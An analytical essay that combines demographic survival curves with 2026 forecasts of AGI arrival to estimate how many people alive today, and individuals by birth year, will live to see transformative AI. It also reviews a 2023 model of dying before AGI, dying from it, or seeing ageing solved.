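China's famine of 1959–1961 killed 15 to 30 million people, according to GeoRank, out of a world population of about three billion. The same share of today's population would be 40 to 80 million people, so even a repeat of one of the twentieth century's worst disasters would change *G* by no more than about one percentage point.

Only a much larger change in mortality than this would affect the count as much as the uncertainty about AI does. A catastrophe that killed one person in ten at random would lower *G* by about nine points in 2035, eight in 2050 and five in 2075.

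### When AI itself changes who is left

If death rates depend on how AI develops, the formula for the expected share needs a separate survival curve for each arrival year. *G*(*t*) then becomes the share alive at time *t* given that transformative AI arrives at *t*.

Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 2035 or 2075. On the baseline curve, 93% of people alive today survive to 2035 and 50% to 2075, so the expected share who live to see it is about 71%. If a late arrival means that AI has been disappointing everywhere, including in medicine, and death rates stop falling as a result, the 2075 figure drops to 45% and the expected share to 69%. But a late arrival also gives medicine forty more years to improve. If death rates therefore fall twice as fast, the 2075 figure is 55% and the expected share is 74%. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, so the baseline estimate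 could be too high or too low.

Bostrom expects little medical benefit from AI just before AGI arrives, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take time to reach enough people to affect death rates worldwide. AI's other benefits would not quickly lower death rates either, because most deaths come from ageing and disease. Harm could come faster, for instance through new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones or a major war set off by rising geopolitical stakes. He concludes that if death rates change dramatically around that time, they are more likely to rise than to fall.

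This is a good argument about the last few years before arrival, but it is much weaker for an arrival in 2060 or 2075, which leaves plenty of time for trials. Bostrom accepts that anti-ageing treatments could come from narrower AI or ordinary research, and that this is more plausible if AGI takes several decades. But he doesn't examine this possibility in much depth. He gives no probability for it, and in his tables of lower mortality, death rates start to fall only when AGI becomes available, so the tables don't cover a breakthrough decades earlier.

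That omission matters because slowing ageing is the only medical change considered here that would move *G* by tens of points. Bostrom imagines the rate of age-related decline falling by 90% within five years. If death rates rose with age at a tenth of the normal speed from 2031, about 85% of people alive today would still be alive in 2050 and 75% in 2075, compared with 79% and 50% in the baseline.

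He says that waiting 50 years under those conditions would carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years at today's rates. This relies on his assumption of a constant 2.5% annual risk of death, under which about a fifth of the population would die in ten years. Given the actual ages of people alive today, a quarter of them would die during the 50-year wait. At the death rates the UN expects, that many would die in about 27 years. The wait would still be far less deadly than it is now, but the difference is smaller than he suggests.

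Actuaries have a practical reason to worry about such a breakthrough, since pension funds and insurers lose money if their customers live longer than expected. The Society of Actuaries' *The Potential Impact of AI on Human Longevity* (2025) collects nine essays, each giving its writer's own views. In one, Emily Dave argues that most projection methods have a "precedent problem" because they extend past trends and so can't anticipate a cause of change without precedent. She adds that they suit short and medium horizons better than long ones, especially when nobody knows when a disruption will come. Her criticism also applies to the cohort study, which projects future death rates from past ones.

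In another essay, Nii Amoo Decardi-Nelson gives the example of a drug that cures cancer, which would lower death rates suddenly and permanently. If cancer causes about one death in six and a cure prevented all of those deaths from 2030, world life expectancy would rise by only two or three years, because the people saved would still die of something else. *G* would be about two points higher in 2050 and three points higher in 2075. IFLScience, reporting on the cohort study, supposed that such a cure would have a much larger effect, sending average lifespans towards 100.

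Stefanos Orfanos, in the same collection, notes that life expectancy has usually risen gradually enough for actuarial methods to keep up. This supports using the UN's trend as the baseline, but as Dave would point out, Orfanos's observation comes from a period without advanced AI.

Disasters can violate the independence assumption in a second way, by delaying AI as well as killing people. Suppose a war kills one person in ten at random and pushes the arrival of transformative AI from 2050 to 2075. The share of today's population who see it falls from 79% to 45%. The delay accounts for 29 points of that 34-point loss, and the war deaths account for only 5.

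## Combining survival with forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

The expected share of people alive today who will see transformative AI ranges from about 35% to about 92%, depending on which current forecast is used for the arrival date. None of the forecasters calculated this share. The figures below come from multiplying their probabilities by the survival curve *G*(*t*) for everyone alive in mid-2026. Where a forecast gives too few dates to do that, the figure relies on a stated guess about the rest of the forecast.

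### What the current forecasts date

Each of these forecasts dates some level of ability rather than transformative AI itself, and the levels differ.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions. Respondents forecast when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this agreement an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen, the experts put the probability at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

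Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. To count, a system must meet four conditions, which include robotic skills. At one point in 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 users had a median of November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

In September 2026, the research group AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers, the series that includes the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the full automation of every occupation by 2098. They answered in December 2024, so the forecasts were already more than 18 months old when published. About 10% of the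 researchers invited replied, and the organizers think the survey under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the journals and conferences used to find respondents.

In a smaller survey from February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Their median answers were 2030 for a 25% chance and 2033 for a 50% chance. They were attending a summit on existential risk, and someone who expects AGI in 2090 is much less likely to make a career of AI safety, so the group was bound to favor early dates.

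### What a median can and can't settle

Suppose a forecaster gives only a median year, *m*. Half the probability then falls before *m*. If all of that half falls right at the start, everyone is alive to see it, and it adds 0.5 to the expected share. If it all falls at *m*, it adds 0.5 × *G*(*m*). The other half falls after *m*, where it adds at most 0.5 × *G*(*m*) and, if AI never comes, nothing. So

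**0.5 × *G*(*m*) ≤ expected share ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 × *G*(*m*)**

For the AI Impacts date of 2042, when about 87% of today's population will still be alive, the expected share of today's population that will live to see transformative AI is between 43% and 93%. For 2098, when about 22% will still be alive, the expected share is between 11% and 61%. For the safety leaders' date of 2033, it is between 47% and 97%.

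The upper limit of these ranges is always 50 percentage points above the lower limit. A median alone, however early, is not enough to conclude that the expected share is above 50%. Even a median of tomorrow is consistent with a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives tomorrow and a 50% chance that it never arrives.

Forecasts that give more percentiles narrow the range. If a forecast splits the probability into *k* equal slices, the same reasoning leaves a range of 1/*k*. The upper limit places each slice at its earliest possible date, and the lower limit places each at its latest. The two limits differ by only one slice, which is counted as "now" in the upper limit and "never" in the lower one. Metaculus gives quartiles, so *k* is 4 and the range should be 25 points wide. The shares alive at its three dates are about 99%, 97% and 92%, which gives limits of 72% and 97%.

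The later percentiles narrow the range most. The safety leaders' 25% date of 2030 narrows theirs only from 47–97% to 48–97%, since nearly everyone alive in 2026 will be alive in both 2030 and 2033. The result depends much more on whether the half of their probability after 2033 falls in 2040 or 2140, which the survey didn't cover.

The two most recent Metaculus forecasts show the same thing. In October 2025 the median was June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. Between the two forecasts the median moved about two and a half years earlier, which changes the share alive at the median date by only two points. But the upper quartile moved almost nine years earlier. Fitting a curve to each set of quartiles (the method is below) gives an expected share alive of 83% for the older forecast and 91% for the newer one, a rise of eight points.

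### The expert panel, worked in full

The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts give an 80% chance. Multiplying the panel's conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (instead of 25%), 40% by 2050 (instead of 50%), and 60% by 2065 (instead of 75%). The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Because 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, interpolating between 2050 and 2065 puts that median at about 2057.

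This leaves five slices of 20% each, the last of which covers every date after 2100 as well as "never". Spreading each slice evenly over its years gives:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives | Average share of today's population alive | Contribution to the expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 95% | 19 points |
| 2039–2050 | 20% | 85% | 17 points |
| 2050–2065 | 20% | 71% | 14 points |
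| 2065–2100 | 20% | 40% | 8 points |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | close to 0% | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 58% |

The panel's forecast implies an expected share of about 58%. Without any assumption about how the probability is spread within each period, the expected share could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The lower limit would fall below 50% if *G* were slightly lower.

Spreading the probability evenly over 2065–2100 probably makes the estimate a little too low. The experts assign 20% to each of three successive periods of 11, 15 and 35 years, so their probability per year falls over time, and more of the last 20% should fall in the 2070s than in the 2090s. If the probability per year instead declines steadily to zero by 2100, the total rises to about 60%.

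The final 20% of the probability can safely count as zero. Even if all of it fell between 2100 and 2120, it would add only about two percentage points, because the youngest people alive today would be in their mid-seventies to mid-nineties by then.

Treating 2050 as an ordinary median is a much larger mistake. It drops the fifth slice and scales up the others to replace it, which raises the estimate from 58% to 73%.

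The panel gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2065 and about a 65% chance of arriving before 2074 or 2075, when *G*, the share of people alive today who are still living, falls to one half. There is therefore about a 65% chance that most people alive today will live to see it.

The 58% may not equal the average of the individual experts' expected shares, because the 80% and the three dates behind it are medians of separate answers, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another. For example, the average would differ if experts who think AGI is unlikely this century also give late dates. The institute's superforecasters gave the same 80% but a conditional median of 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. If their other percentiles are also three years earlier, their expected share is two or three points higher.

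### The other forecasts

Metaculus gives no dates beyond its upper quartile, so the last 25% of its probability has to be estimated with a fitted curve. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, matches all three quartiles to within a few months. Its median is 4.35 years from mid-2026, and its standard deviation is 1.33 on the log scale. Combining this distribution with *G* gives an expected 91% of people alive today living to see transformative AI, and a 96% chance that most of them do.

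The fitted curve has only 0.3% of its probability after 2199. In an older, undated copy of Metaculus' *date of artificial general intelligence*, the users' forecast had 2.3% after that year. Moving two more percentage points past 2199 would lower the expected share to about 89%.

Using the AI Impacts results takes more guesswork. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the dates were 2037 and 2116. In both cases, the wait for 50% was about seven times the wait for 10%. If the new answers follow the same pattern, they fit a constant chance of arrival of 3.9% a year for high-level machine intelligence and 0.9% a year for every occupation. A lognormal curve with a longer tail fits the same 10% and 50% points about as well.

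For high-level machine intelligence, the constant-chance curve gives an expected share of 75% and the lognormal gives 67%. The eight-point gap comes entirely from how slowly each curve accumulates its remaining probability after the median. For the automation of every occupation, the two curves hardly differ, at 35% and 37%, because so much of the forecast's probability lies beyond the lifetime of anyone now alive that its exact distribution makes little difference.

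For the safety leaders, a lognormal distribution fitted through 2030 and 2033 implies that 92% of people alive today will live to see transformative AI. This is the least reliable of the estimates, because it infers the whole later half of the distribution by mirroring the earlier half. If the safety leaders gave a 10% chance that transformative AI never arrives, the estimate would fall to 83%.

### Do most people alive today see it?

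The popular claim can be read in three ways. The last column below gives figures for the third, using a 31-year-old who faces worldwide death rates as the typical person.

| Forecast | Expected share | Chance that most people alive today see the arrival | Chance that a 31-year-old sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 58% | 65% | 65% |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 91% | 96% | 95% |
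| AI Impacts, machines better at every task | 67–75% | 73–84% | 73–83% |
| AI Impacts, every occupation automatable | 35–37% | 36–39% | 37–40% |
| Safety leaders, over 90% of jobs automatable | 92% | 99% | 97% |

The three readings of "most people alive today will see it" agree under each of these five forecasts, though in principle they could differ. All three are true under four of the forecasts and false under the forecast for every occupation. For now, then, disagreement over the claim is about which event is meant and which forecasters to believe, and the choice of reading hardly matters.

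The expected share is below the other two measures in every row. The typical person is 31 and will outlive most of the older half of the population, whose lower chances of living to see transformative AI pull the average down.

Someone who doesn't fully trust any one of these forecasts can combine them. The expected share for a mixture of forecasts is the weighted average of their expected shares, which isn't true of medians. Weighting the expert panel, Metaculus and the AI Impacts forecast for tasks (at 71%, the middle of its range) equally gives 73%. If the expert panel's forecast, which gives 58%, is combined with the forecast for every occupation, the share falls below one half only when the occupation forecast gets more than a third of the weight. If Metaculus is used instead of the expert panel, the occupation forecast needs about three-quarters of the weight.

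### Forecasts for 2027

Much of the argument about timelines in late 2026 is over whether AI will surpass human experts within about a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and they all expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario.

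Their biggest reason is a report by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice as fast as it was historically and that AI causes roughly 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026 was under 4% in even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's own models.

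It is hard to judge from outside how reliable that report is. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

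Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trends used to forecast AI progress are misleading. Those trends mostly come from benchmark tasks that a program can grade as right or wrong. According to Naam, internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter pieces of real work than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

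Although heated, this dispute makes little difference to the share of people who will live to see transformative AI. About 95 million of the people alive in mid-2026 will have died by the end of 2027, so roughly 99% would live to see AI if it arrived then, compared with 97% if it arrived in 2030.

A higher probability of arrival before 2028 matters more to someone who started with the expert panel's forecast, because the added probability comes from late dates and "never". Assigning 35% to arrival before 2028 and spreading the rest as the panel does raises the expected share from 58% to about 73%. Assigning 65% raises it to about 85%.

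The estimate by Lifland and colleagues is also conditional. It assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they are urging one. A reader who accepts 60% on that assumption but sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would push arrival past 2027 would get an unconditional probability of 40%.

### Which input matters most

Moving every arrival ten years later, adding 20 points to "never" and freezing death rates change the answer by very different amounts:

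| Change | Expert panel: expected share | Expert panel: chance that most people see it | Metaculus: expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| Every arrival comes ten years later | 49% | 59% | 82% |
| 20 more points on "never" | 44% | 49% | 73% |
| Death rates stay at 2026 levels | 56% | 63% | 91% |

In the second change, the added 20 percentage points come from the earlier dates in proportion to their probabilities, so the panel's chance of AGI before 2100 falls from 80% to 60%.

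The chance that transformative AI never comes, or comes only after 2100, matters most. It lowers the estimate more than a ten-year delay does under both forecasts, and it is the only one of the three changes that brings the chance that a majority of people alive today will see transformative AI below one half under the panel's forecast. Freezing death rates has little effect, lowering the estimate by less than two percentage points under the panel's forecast and by about half a point under Metaculus's.

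Delay only slightly lowers the share of people alive today who will live to see transformative AI, because *G* falls slowly at first. One year of delay lowers the share by 0.75 percentage points in the late 2020s, about one point around 2050 and 1.2 points in the 2060s and 2070s. Moving one percentage point of probability from arrival to "never" lowers it by an average of 0.73 points for the panel and 0.91 for Metaculus, because 73% and 91% of people, respectively, would have been alive at arrival. For the panel, a ten-year delay lowers the share by about as much as moving 12 points of probability to "never".

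The chance that transformative AI never arrives is the part of the question that forecasters answer least often. The safety leaders were not asked about it, the curves fitted to the AI Impacts survey give it zero probability, and on Metaculus it is whatever probability falls beyond the end of the scale. Only the expert panel directly estimated the chance that transformative AI won't arrive this century. Its figure of 20% is about nine times the 2.3% that Metaculus users once put beyond 2199. The expected share of people alive today who will live to see transformative AI depends more on whether 2% or 20% is nearer the truth than on whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2040.

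### How the definition changes the answer

In the AI Impacts survey, changing the question from every task to every occupation moves the 50% date by 56 years and cuts the expected share from 75% to 35%. As in 2023, the researchers can't fully explain the gap. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that are better and cheaper at every task should also be able to do every occupation. That makes it hard to accept both dates. It therefore seems wrong to read the two percentages as the shares who will see two separate events. They are closer to two answers from one profession to nearly the same question, and the difference between them is a fair measure of how unreliable these survey dates are.

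Physical work matters less in the shorter forecasts. Some of the safety leaders said they had given later dates because of jobs like construction work and barbering, and one estimated the difference at one to three years. For dates around 2033, a three-year shift changes *G* by less than three points.

At the other extreme, some researchers think that AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% said that AGI exists and only 3.9% said that it can't be built. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. For those who said it exists, everyone alive today has already lived to see it. The poll is small and its sampling is unclear, but it shows that some researchers think AGI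 has already arrived when the definition is looser. The expert panel used a more demanding definition and gave only a 20% chance of arrival by 2039.

Other milestones concern only research, such as the superhuman researcher in *AI 2027*. Tentative extrapolations in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggest that by mid-2028 AI will automate AI research projects that last months. About 98 or 99% of people alive today will still be alive then. But the world could look much the same when that happens, and it would count as transformative only through what the automated researchers went on to produce.

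The closest thing to a forecast of transformative AI itself comes from another question in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". The scale ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at Level 9 in 2040 and an 11% chance of being at Level 10. Agriculture is one of the two comparisons in Karnofsky's definition, so counting both levels as transformative gives roughly a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040. The superforecasters' answers give about 32%.

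The 35% is higher than the 20% that the same panel gives to AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may arise because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, and a few very confident people raise an average more than a median. But the forecasts also make sense if AI can transform the world before it beats top professionals at every desk job, as Karnofsky suggested it could. In that case, AGI dates understate the share of people who will see transformative AI.

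Like a median, a single probability for 2040 doesn't determine the expected share. A 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040 is consistent with an expected share anywhere from 31%, if it never arrives after 2040, to 93%, if it arrives immediately afterwards. If the yearly chance that gives 35% by 2040, about 3%, continues unchanged, the expected share is 69%, and there is a 77% chance that most people alive today will see the transformation. These last two figures depend heavily on the yearly chance staying the same for decades, though the estimate does at least rest on a question about AI's effects.

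### The lag between invention and use

A lag of *d* years between arrival and widespread effects lowers the expected share exactly as moving every arrival *d* years later would.

| Years from arrival to widespread effects | Expert panel | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 91% |
| 5 | 54% | 87% |
| 10 | 49% | 82% |
| 20 | 41% | 72% |

A ten-year lag is enough to take the panel's expected share just below half. The chance that *most* people live to see the effects stays above half until the lag exceeds about 17 years. With a lag of *d* years, AGI has to arrive *d* years before 2074 or 2075 for most people to see the effects, and the panel's unconditional median is 2057. Only with a lag of 10 to 17 years do the readings of the popular claim give different answers under a current forecast, because most people probably live to see a transformed world but the expected share is under 50%.

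How much lag to add depends on what the forecast already includes. The safety leaders and the AI Impacts respondents forecast when machines could do the work, so any time needed to build and install them has to be added. The expert panel's AGI has to be on sale, and most of the panel has to have noticed it, so that forecast already includes some of the lag. But this AGI may still cost five times as much as a human worker, and few employers would replace their staff at that price.

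Zvi distinguishes the time until AI has a given ability from the time until it affects the physical world, and notes that people arguing about timelines often mean different ones. The gap between the two could be short if the AI itself speeds up deployment. Naam's figures suggest a longer gap for today's systems, which do well on tidy tasks but manage much less in real offices. Adoption might be lagging, or benchmarks might overstate ability, in which case the ability itself is further off. Either kind of delay lowers the expected share of people alive today who will live to see transformative AI, and delays of the same length lower it by the same amount.

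## One person's chances, by year of birth

In the US, a 76-year-old man has about a 2% chance of being alive in 2050, and a newborn boy has about a 98% chance. An average over everyone alive today is a poor guide to either one's chances.

For one person aged *x*, the population formula reduces to the survival ratio *l*(*x* + *t*) / *l*(*x*), which is the number of survivors in the life table at age *x* + *t* divided by the number at age *x*.

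Take an American man born in 1975, who is 51 in 2026. The Social Security Administration's table has 90,659 men surviving to age 51, 87,056 to age 57 and 62,797 to age 75. Dividing the second and third numbers by the first gives him a 96% chance of reaching 2032 and a 69% chance of reaching 2050. The same division gives these chances for people born in other years:

| Year of birth | Men alive in 2032 | Women alive in 2032 | Men alive in 2050 | Women alive in 2050 |
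|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 74% | 80% | 2% | 4% |
| 1975 | 96% | 98% | 69% | 79% |
| 2001 | 99% | over 99% | 93% | 97% |
| 2026 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

If transformative AI comes in 2050 instead of 2032, the newborn boy's chance of seeing it drops by about one percentage point. The drop is about 6 points for the man born in 2001, 27 for the man born in 1975 and 72 for the man born in 1950.

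The table keeps death rates at their 2023 level. If they fall as fast as the UN expects for the world, a man born in 1975 has about a 73% chance of reaching 2050 instead of 69%. His own health could easily change his chances by more than that, since the table averages over smokers, marathon runners and people who already have cancer.

Nobody knows the arrival date, so the next step is to average these chances over a forecast. Using the curve fitted to the 2026 Metaculus forecast, and the expert panel's forecast with its 20% for "after 2100, or never", American men have these chances of being alive when AGI arrives:

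| Year of birth | Metaculus | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 67% | 17% |
| 1975 | 89% | 45% |
| 2001 | 95% | 65% |
| 2026 | 97% | 76% |

The oldest man's chances differ fourfold depending on the forecast. For the newborn, almost all of the gap between forecasts comes from the panel's last 20%. His 76% is a minimum, because about 65% of boys born in 2026 would still be alive in 2100 even at today's death rates, and an arrival soon after that date would add to his chances.

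### A model with five endings

To benefit from AGI, a person must live until it arrives and then survive its arrival. *Immortality or death by AGI*, a pseudonymous 2023 post subtitled *AKA My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, models both stages.

The method is Monte Carlo simulation, which means generating many random lives and counting how they end. FlowingData, a website about data graphics, uses a simple version to show readers when they might die. Its program looks up the chance of surviving one year at the reader's age, draws a random result, and repeats this for each later age until the simulated person dies. The 2023 model adds AGI to the process:

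1. It draws an arrival year from a lognormal distribution with a median of 2034, which the post's author adjusted by eye to resemble a Metaculus forecast.
2. Until that year, the person faces the death rates in the US life table for men.
3. If the person is still alive at the arrival, they survive AGI with a probability that depends on the date. The probability is low for early dates and levels off at 98% for late ones.
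4. If humanity survives, there is an 80% chance that someone eventually solves ageing.
5. The solution takes a random length of time, five years on average, and people go on dying at the usual rates until it comes.

For someone born in 2001, the results were:

| Ending | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
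| Survives AGI, but dies before the solution comes | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |

Of every 100 simulated people, 90 are alive when AGI arrives, and it kills 35 of them (39%). Of the 55 who survive, a fifth (11) live in a world where ageing is never solved. Of the other 44, one dies before ageing is solved.

The post doesn't give the spread of its arrival distribution, but a standard deviation of about 1.1 on the log scale reproduces its 10% chance that someone born in 2001 dies before AGI. With that spread, about two-thirds of the 10% comes from arrivals after 2073, when that person would be over 72. Cases where AGI arrives in the first 20 years and the person dies before it contribute only about one percentage point. The author guesses that healthy living and avoiding danger would improve a person's chances by about one percentage point. That seems about right, because young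 people who die before AGI in this model usually die of old age.

Most of the inputs are personal estimates. The author chose the 80% chance that ageing is solved "without much thinking about it" and calls the curve for surviving AGI very rough. The main reasons given for the other 20% are that the world replaces living humans with something it values more, or that a later catastrophe kills everyone. The 11% who survive AGI without seeing ageing solved therefore include people who die in these ways as well as people who die of old age.

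The model also holds death rates constant until AGI, on the assumption that better medicine and the risks of nuclear war and engineered diseases roughly offset each other. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that you can't just assume two unrelated processes cancel out. The author conceded that life expectancy would probably rise before AGI, especially if AGI is more than ten years away, and that this would lower the chance of dying first. The correction is small for someone born in 2001, because much of the 10% comes from cases where AGI arrives in the 2090s or later, and it would take a very large medical advance to keep them alive until then.

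### Later arrival, lower risk

The author ran the model again with assumptions the post calls more conventional. In this version, AGI arrives later, and the chance that it kills everyone falls exponentially from 15% if it arrives in 2023 to 1% if it arrives in 2060, halving about every nine and a half years.

The post describes its later timelines as twice as long as Metaculus's in one passage and three times as long, with a median of 2056, in another. The first run's median was 11 years after 2023. Tripling that gives 33 years, or 2056, while doubling it gives only 2045, so the run with later dates must have used the tripled timelines.

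The post gives the second run's results mainly as a graph. The two most likely outcomes are dying before AGI and living to see ageing solved, and for most birth years the chance of dying from AGI is between 1% and 4%. Rebuilding the run with the same spread of 1.1 gives someone born in 2001 about a 35% chance of dying before AGI, a 3% chance of dying from it and a 48% chance of seeing ageing solved. With doubled dates, the chance of dying before AGI would be about 23%.

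Their chance of seeing ageing solved is therefore slightly higher in the second run (48%) than in the first (43%), even though AGI takes three times as long. The risk is also lower in the second run, which more than makes up for the longer wait.

### The 10% with 2026 forecasts

The first run used Metaculus users' 2023 median forecast for AGI, which was 2034. By 2026 their median had moved to November 2030. With the newer forecast, the chance that a man born in 2001 dies before AGI falls from 10% to about 5%. He has also turned 25 in the meantime, but this changes his chance little.

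With the expert panel's forecast, the chance of not living to see AGI rises to about 35%, of which 20 points are the chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100. The rebuilt second run gives almost the same figure, with a median date of 2056 compared with the panel's 2057. The assumptions the author called more conventional in 2023 are still close to the median expert's view three years later, at least on dates.

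The model assumes AGI is more dangerous if it arrives early, so moving the median from 2034 to 2030 would lower the 10% but raise the 35% chance of dying from AGI. The size of that increase depends on a risk curve that one person drew in 2023, before most of the evidence people now argue about was available.

Other people's risk estimates give very different results. The post *My P(doom) is 17.42%* predicts AGI by 2040 and a 17.42% chance of disaster. If that figure is the chance that AGI kills someone who is alive when it arrives, then under the newer Metaculus forecast and the 2023 model's other assumptions, a man born in 2001 has about a 5% chance of dying before AGI, a 17% chance of dying from it and a 62% chance of seeing ageing solved. The first of these rests on a published forecast, while the other two depend mostly on how dangerous the modeller thinks AGI is.

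### Three meanings of "alive"

Causes of death are competing risks. Someone who dies of a heart attack in 2030 can't die from AGI in 2035, so preventing the heart attack raises their chance of dying from AGI.

A commenter on *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* pointed out an error in its earlier spreadsheet model. The spreadsheet multiplied each year's chance of natural death by the chance of still being alive, but it didn't do the same for deaths from AGI, so it counted some people as killed by AGI after they had already died.

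The size of this mistake depends on age. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive in 2050 and has a 40% chance of killing everyone then alive. Ignoring the chance of dying before 2050 gives every person a 40% chance of being killed by AGI. The correct figure is about 37% for the man born in 2001, who has a 93% chance of living to 2050, and under 1% for the man born in 1950. This is why the commenter's correction made only a modest difference to a calculation about dying young.

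The same commenter also pointed out that the most likely cause of dying young can still be unlikely, because dying young is itself unlikely. This applies to the 2023 model's second run, but not to its first, where the chance of dying from AGI is 35%.

Because of competing risks, a person's chance of being alive in the first run also depends on the moment chosen. It is 90% when AGI arrives, 55% just after and 43% when medicine solves ageing. The first figure matches the expected share of the population. Someone deciding whether to save for a retirement after AGI needs the second, and someone hoping to live for centuries needs the third.

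The two are easy to confuse. The post mentions a "rough 50/50 chance at immortality given surviving AGI", but its results give 78% (43 out of 55) for people who survive AGI. The chance is close to half only for people who live *until* AGI (43 out of 90, or 48%).

Removing one risk would not save everyone it would have killed. If AGI killed nobody, the 43% would rise to about 70% rather than 78%, because the 35 in every 100 who would have died from it would still face the one-in-five chance that nobody solves ageing, and a few would die during the wait.

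In an appendix, the author gives someone born around 1990 a 40% chance of having the option to live indefinitely, assumes 60% would take it, and concludes that they have a 24% chance of living to 1,000. This leaves out every cause of death other than ageing, such as car crashes. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, one in every 1,400 people would die each year. At that rate, someone in their mid-forties has only about an even chance of reaching 1,000. This would reduce the 24% to about 12%, unless AI also made accidents, murders and infections much rarer, which Bostrom thinks it could.

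### How long would medicine take?

The assumed five-year lag drew the sharpest objection. The author thinks of solving ageing as requiring some amount of "intellectual labor", which AGI would make far cheaper and more plentiful. The author acknowledges very wide uncertainty about both the amount needed and the speed-up, and uses an exponential distribution to keep the model simple.

Under that distribution, half the simulated solutions come within three and a half years of AGI, and 18% come within the first year. Fewer than 2% take more than 20 years.

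A commenter on the post called this "an extremely wild claim". The commenter argued that researchers have barely managed to slow ageing in parts of the body, and that experiments on ageing require people to age, which takes the same time however clever the experimenter is.

In reply, one LessWrong commenter argued that the first treatments need only slow ageing enough to keep people alive until better technology arrives, such as artificial replacements for failing body parts. Another thought that ageing is not mysterious and that a superintelligence would have far more thinking power than the problem needs, but that new industry might take months or years to build up.

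The objection is strong against an 18% chance of success in the first year, but the length of the experiments depends on who is in them. Showing directly that a treatment at 30 prevents deaths at 80 takes fifty years. A treatment for people who are already 80 could show results much sooner, because so many of them would otherwise die. In a trial with 1,000 American men of 80 in each group, about 56 of the untreated men would die within a year. If the treatment halved their risk, about 28 of the treated men would die, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A weaker treatment, which stopped their risk from rising with age but didn't lower it, would take longer to detect. After five years, about 300 untreated men and 250 treated men would have died.

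So human trials need not add decades, but several rounds of trials, then manufacture and distribution, could easily take more than five years. Regulation could add more time. One LessWrong commenter imagined governments keeping AGI contained in laboratories for 20 or 30 years, without anyone using it at full power on problems like ageing. Another doubted that the delay could last that long without a ban on AI research and controls on the chips it uses.

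The age of the person decides how much this dispute matters. If AGI arrives in 2032 and harms nobody, American men alive today have these chances of living until the treatment comes:

| Year of birth | No lag | 5 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 74% | 48% | under 1% | 0% |
| 1975 | 96% | 91% | 64% | 32% |
| 2001 | 99% | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| 2026 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

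The 2023 model assumes a short lag, which makes little difference for a man of 25 because he is unlikely to die in the next 20 years. For a man of 76, the length of the lag matters as much as the date transformative AI arrives.

For the young, the assumed 80% chance that anyone ever solves ageing matters more than the lag. One commenter thought 80% too high because they saw more than a 20% chance that the people choosing the AI's values would oppose immortality. Another wondered whether even 40% was too optimistic. Replacing 80% with 40% would cut the model's chance of seeing ageing solved from 43% to about 22%, since that chance is proportional to this input.

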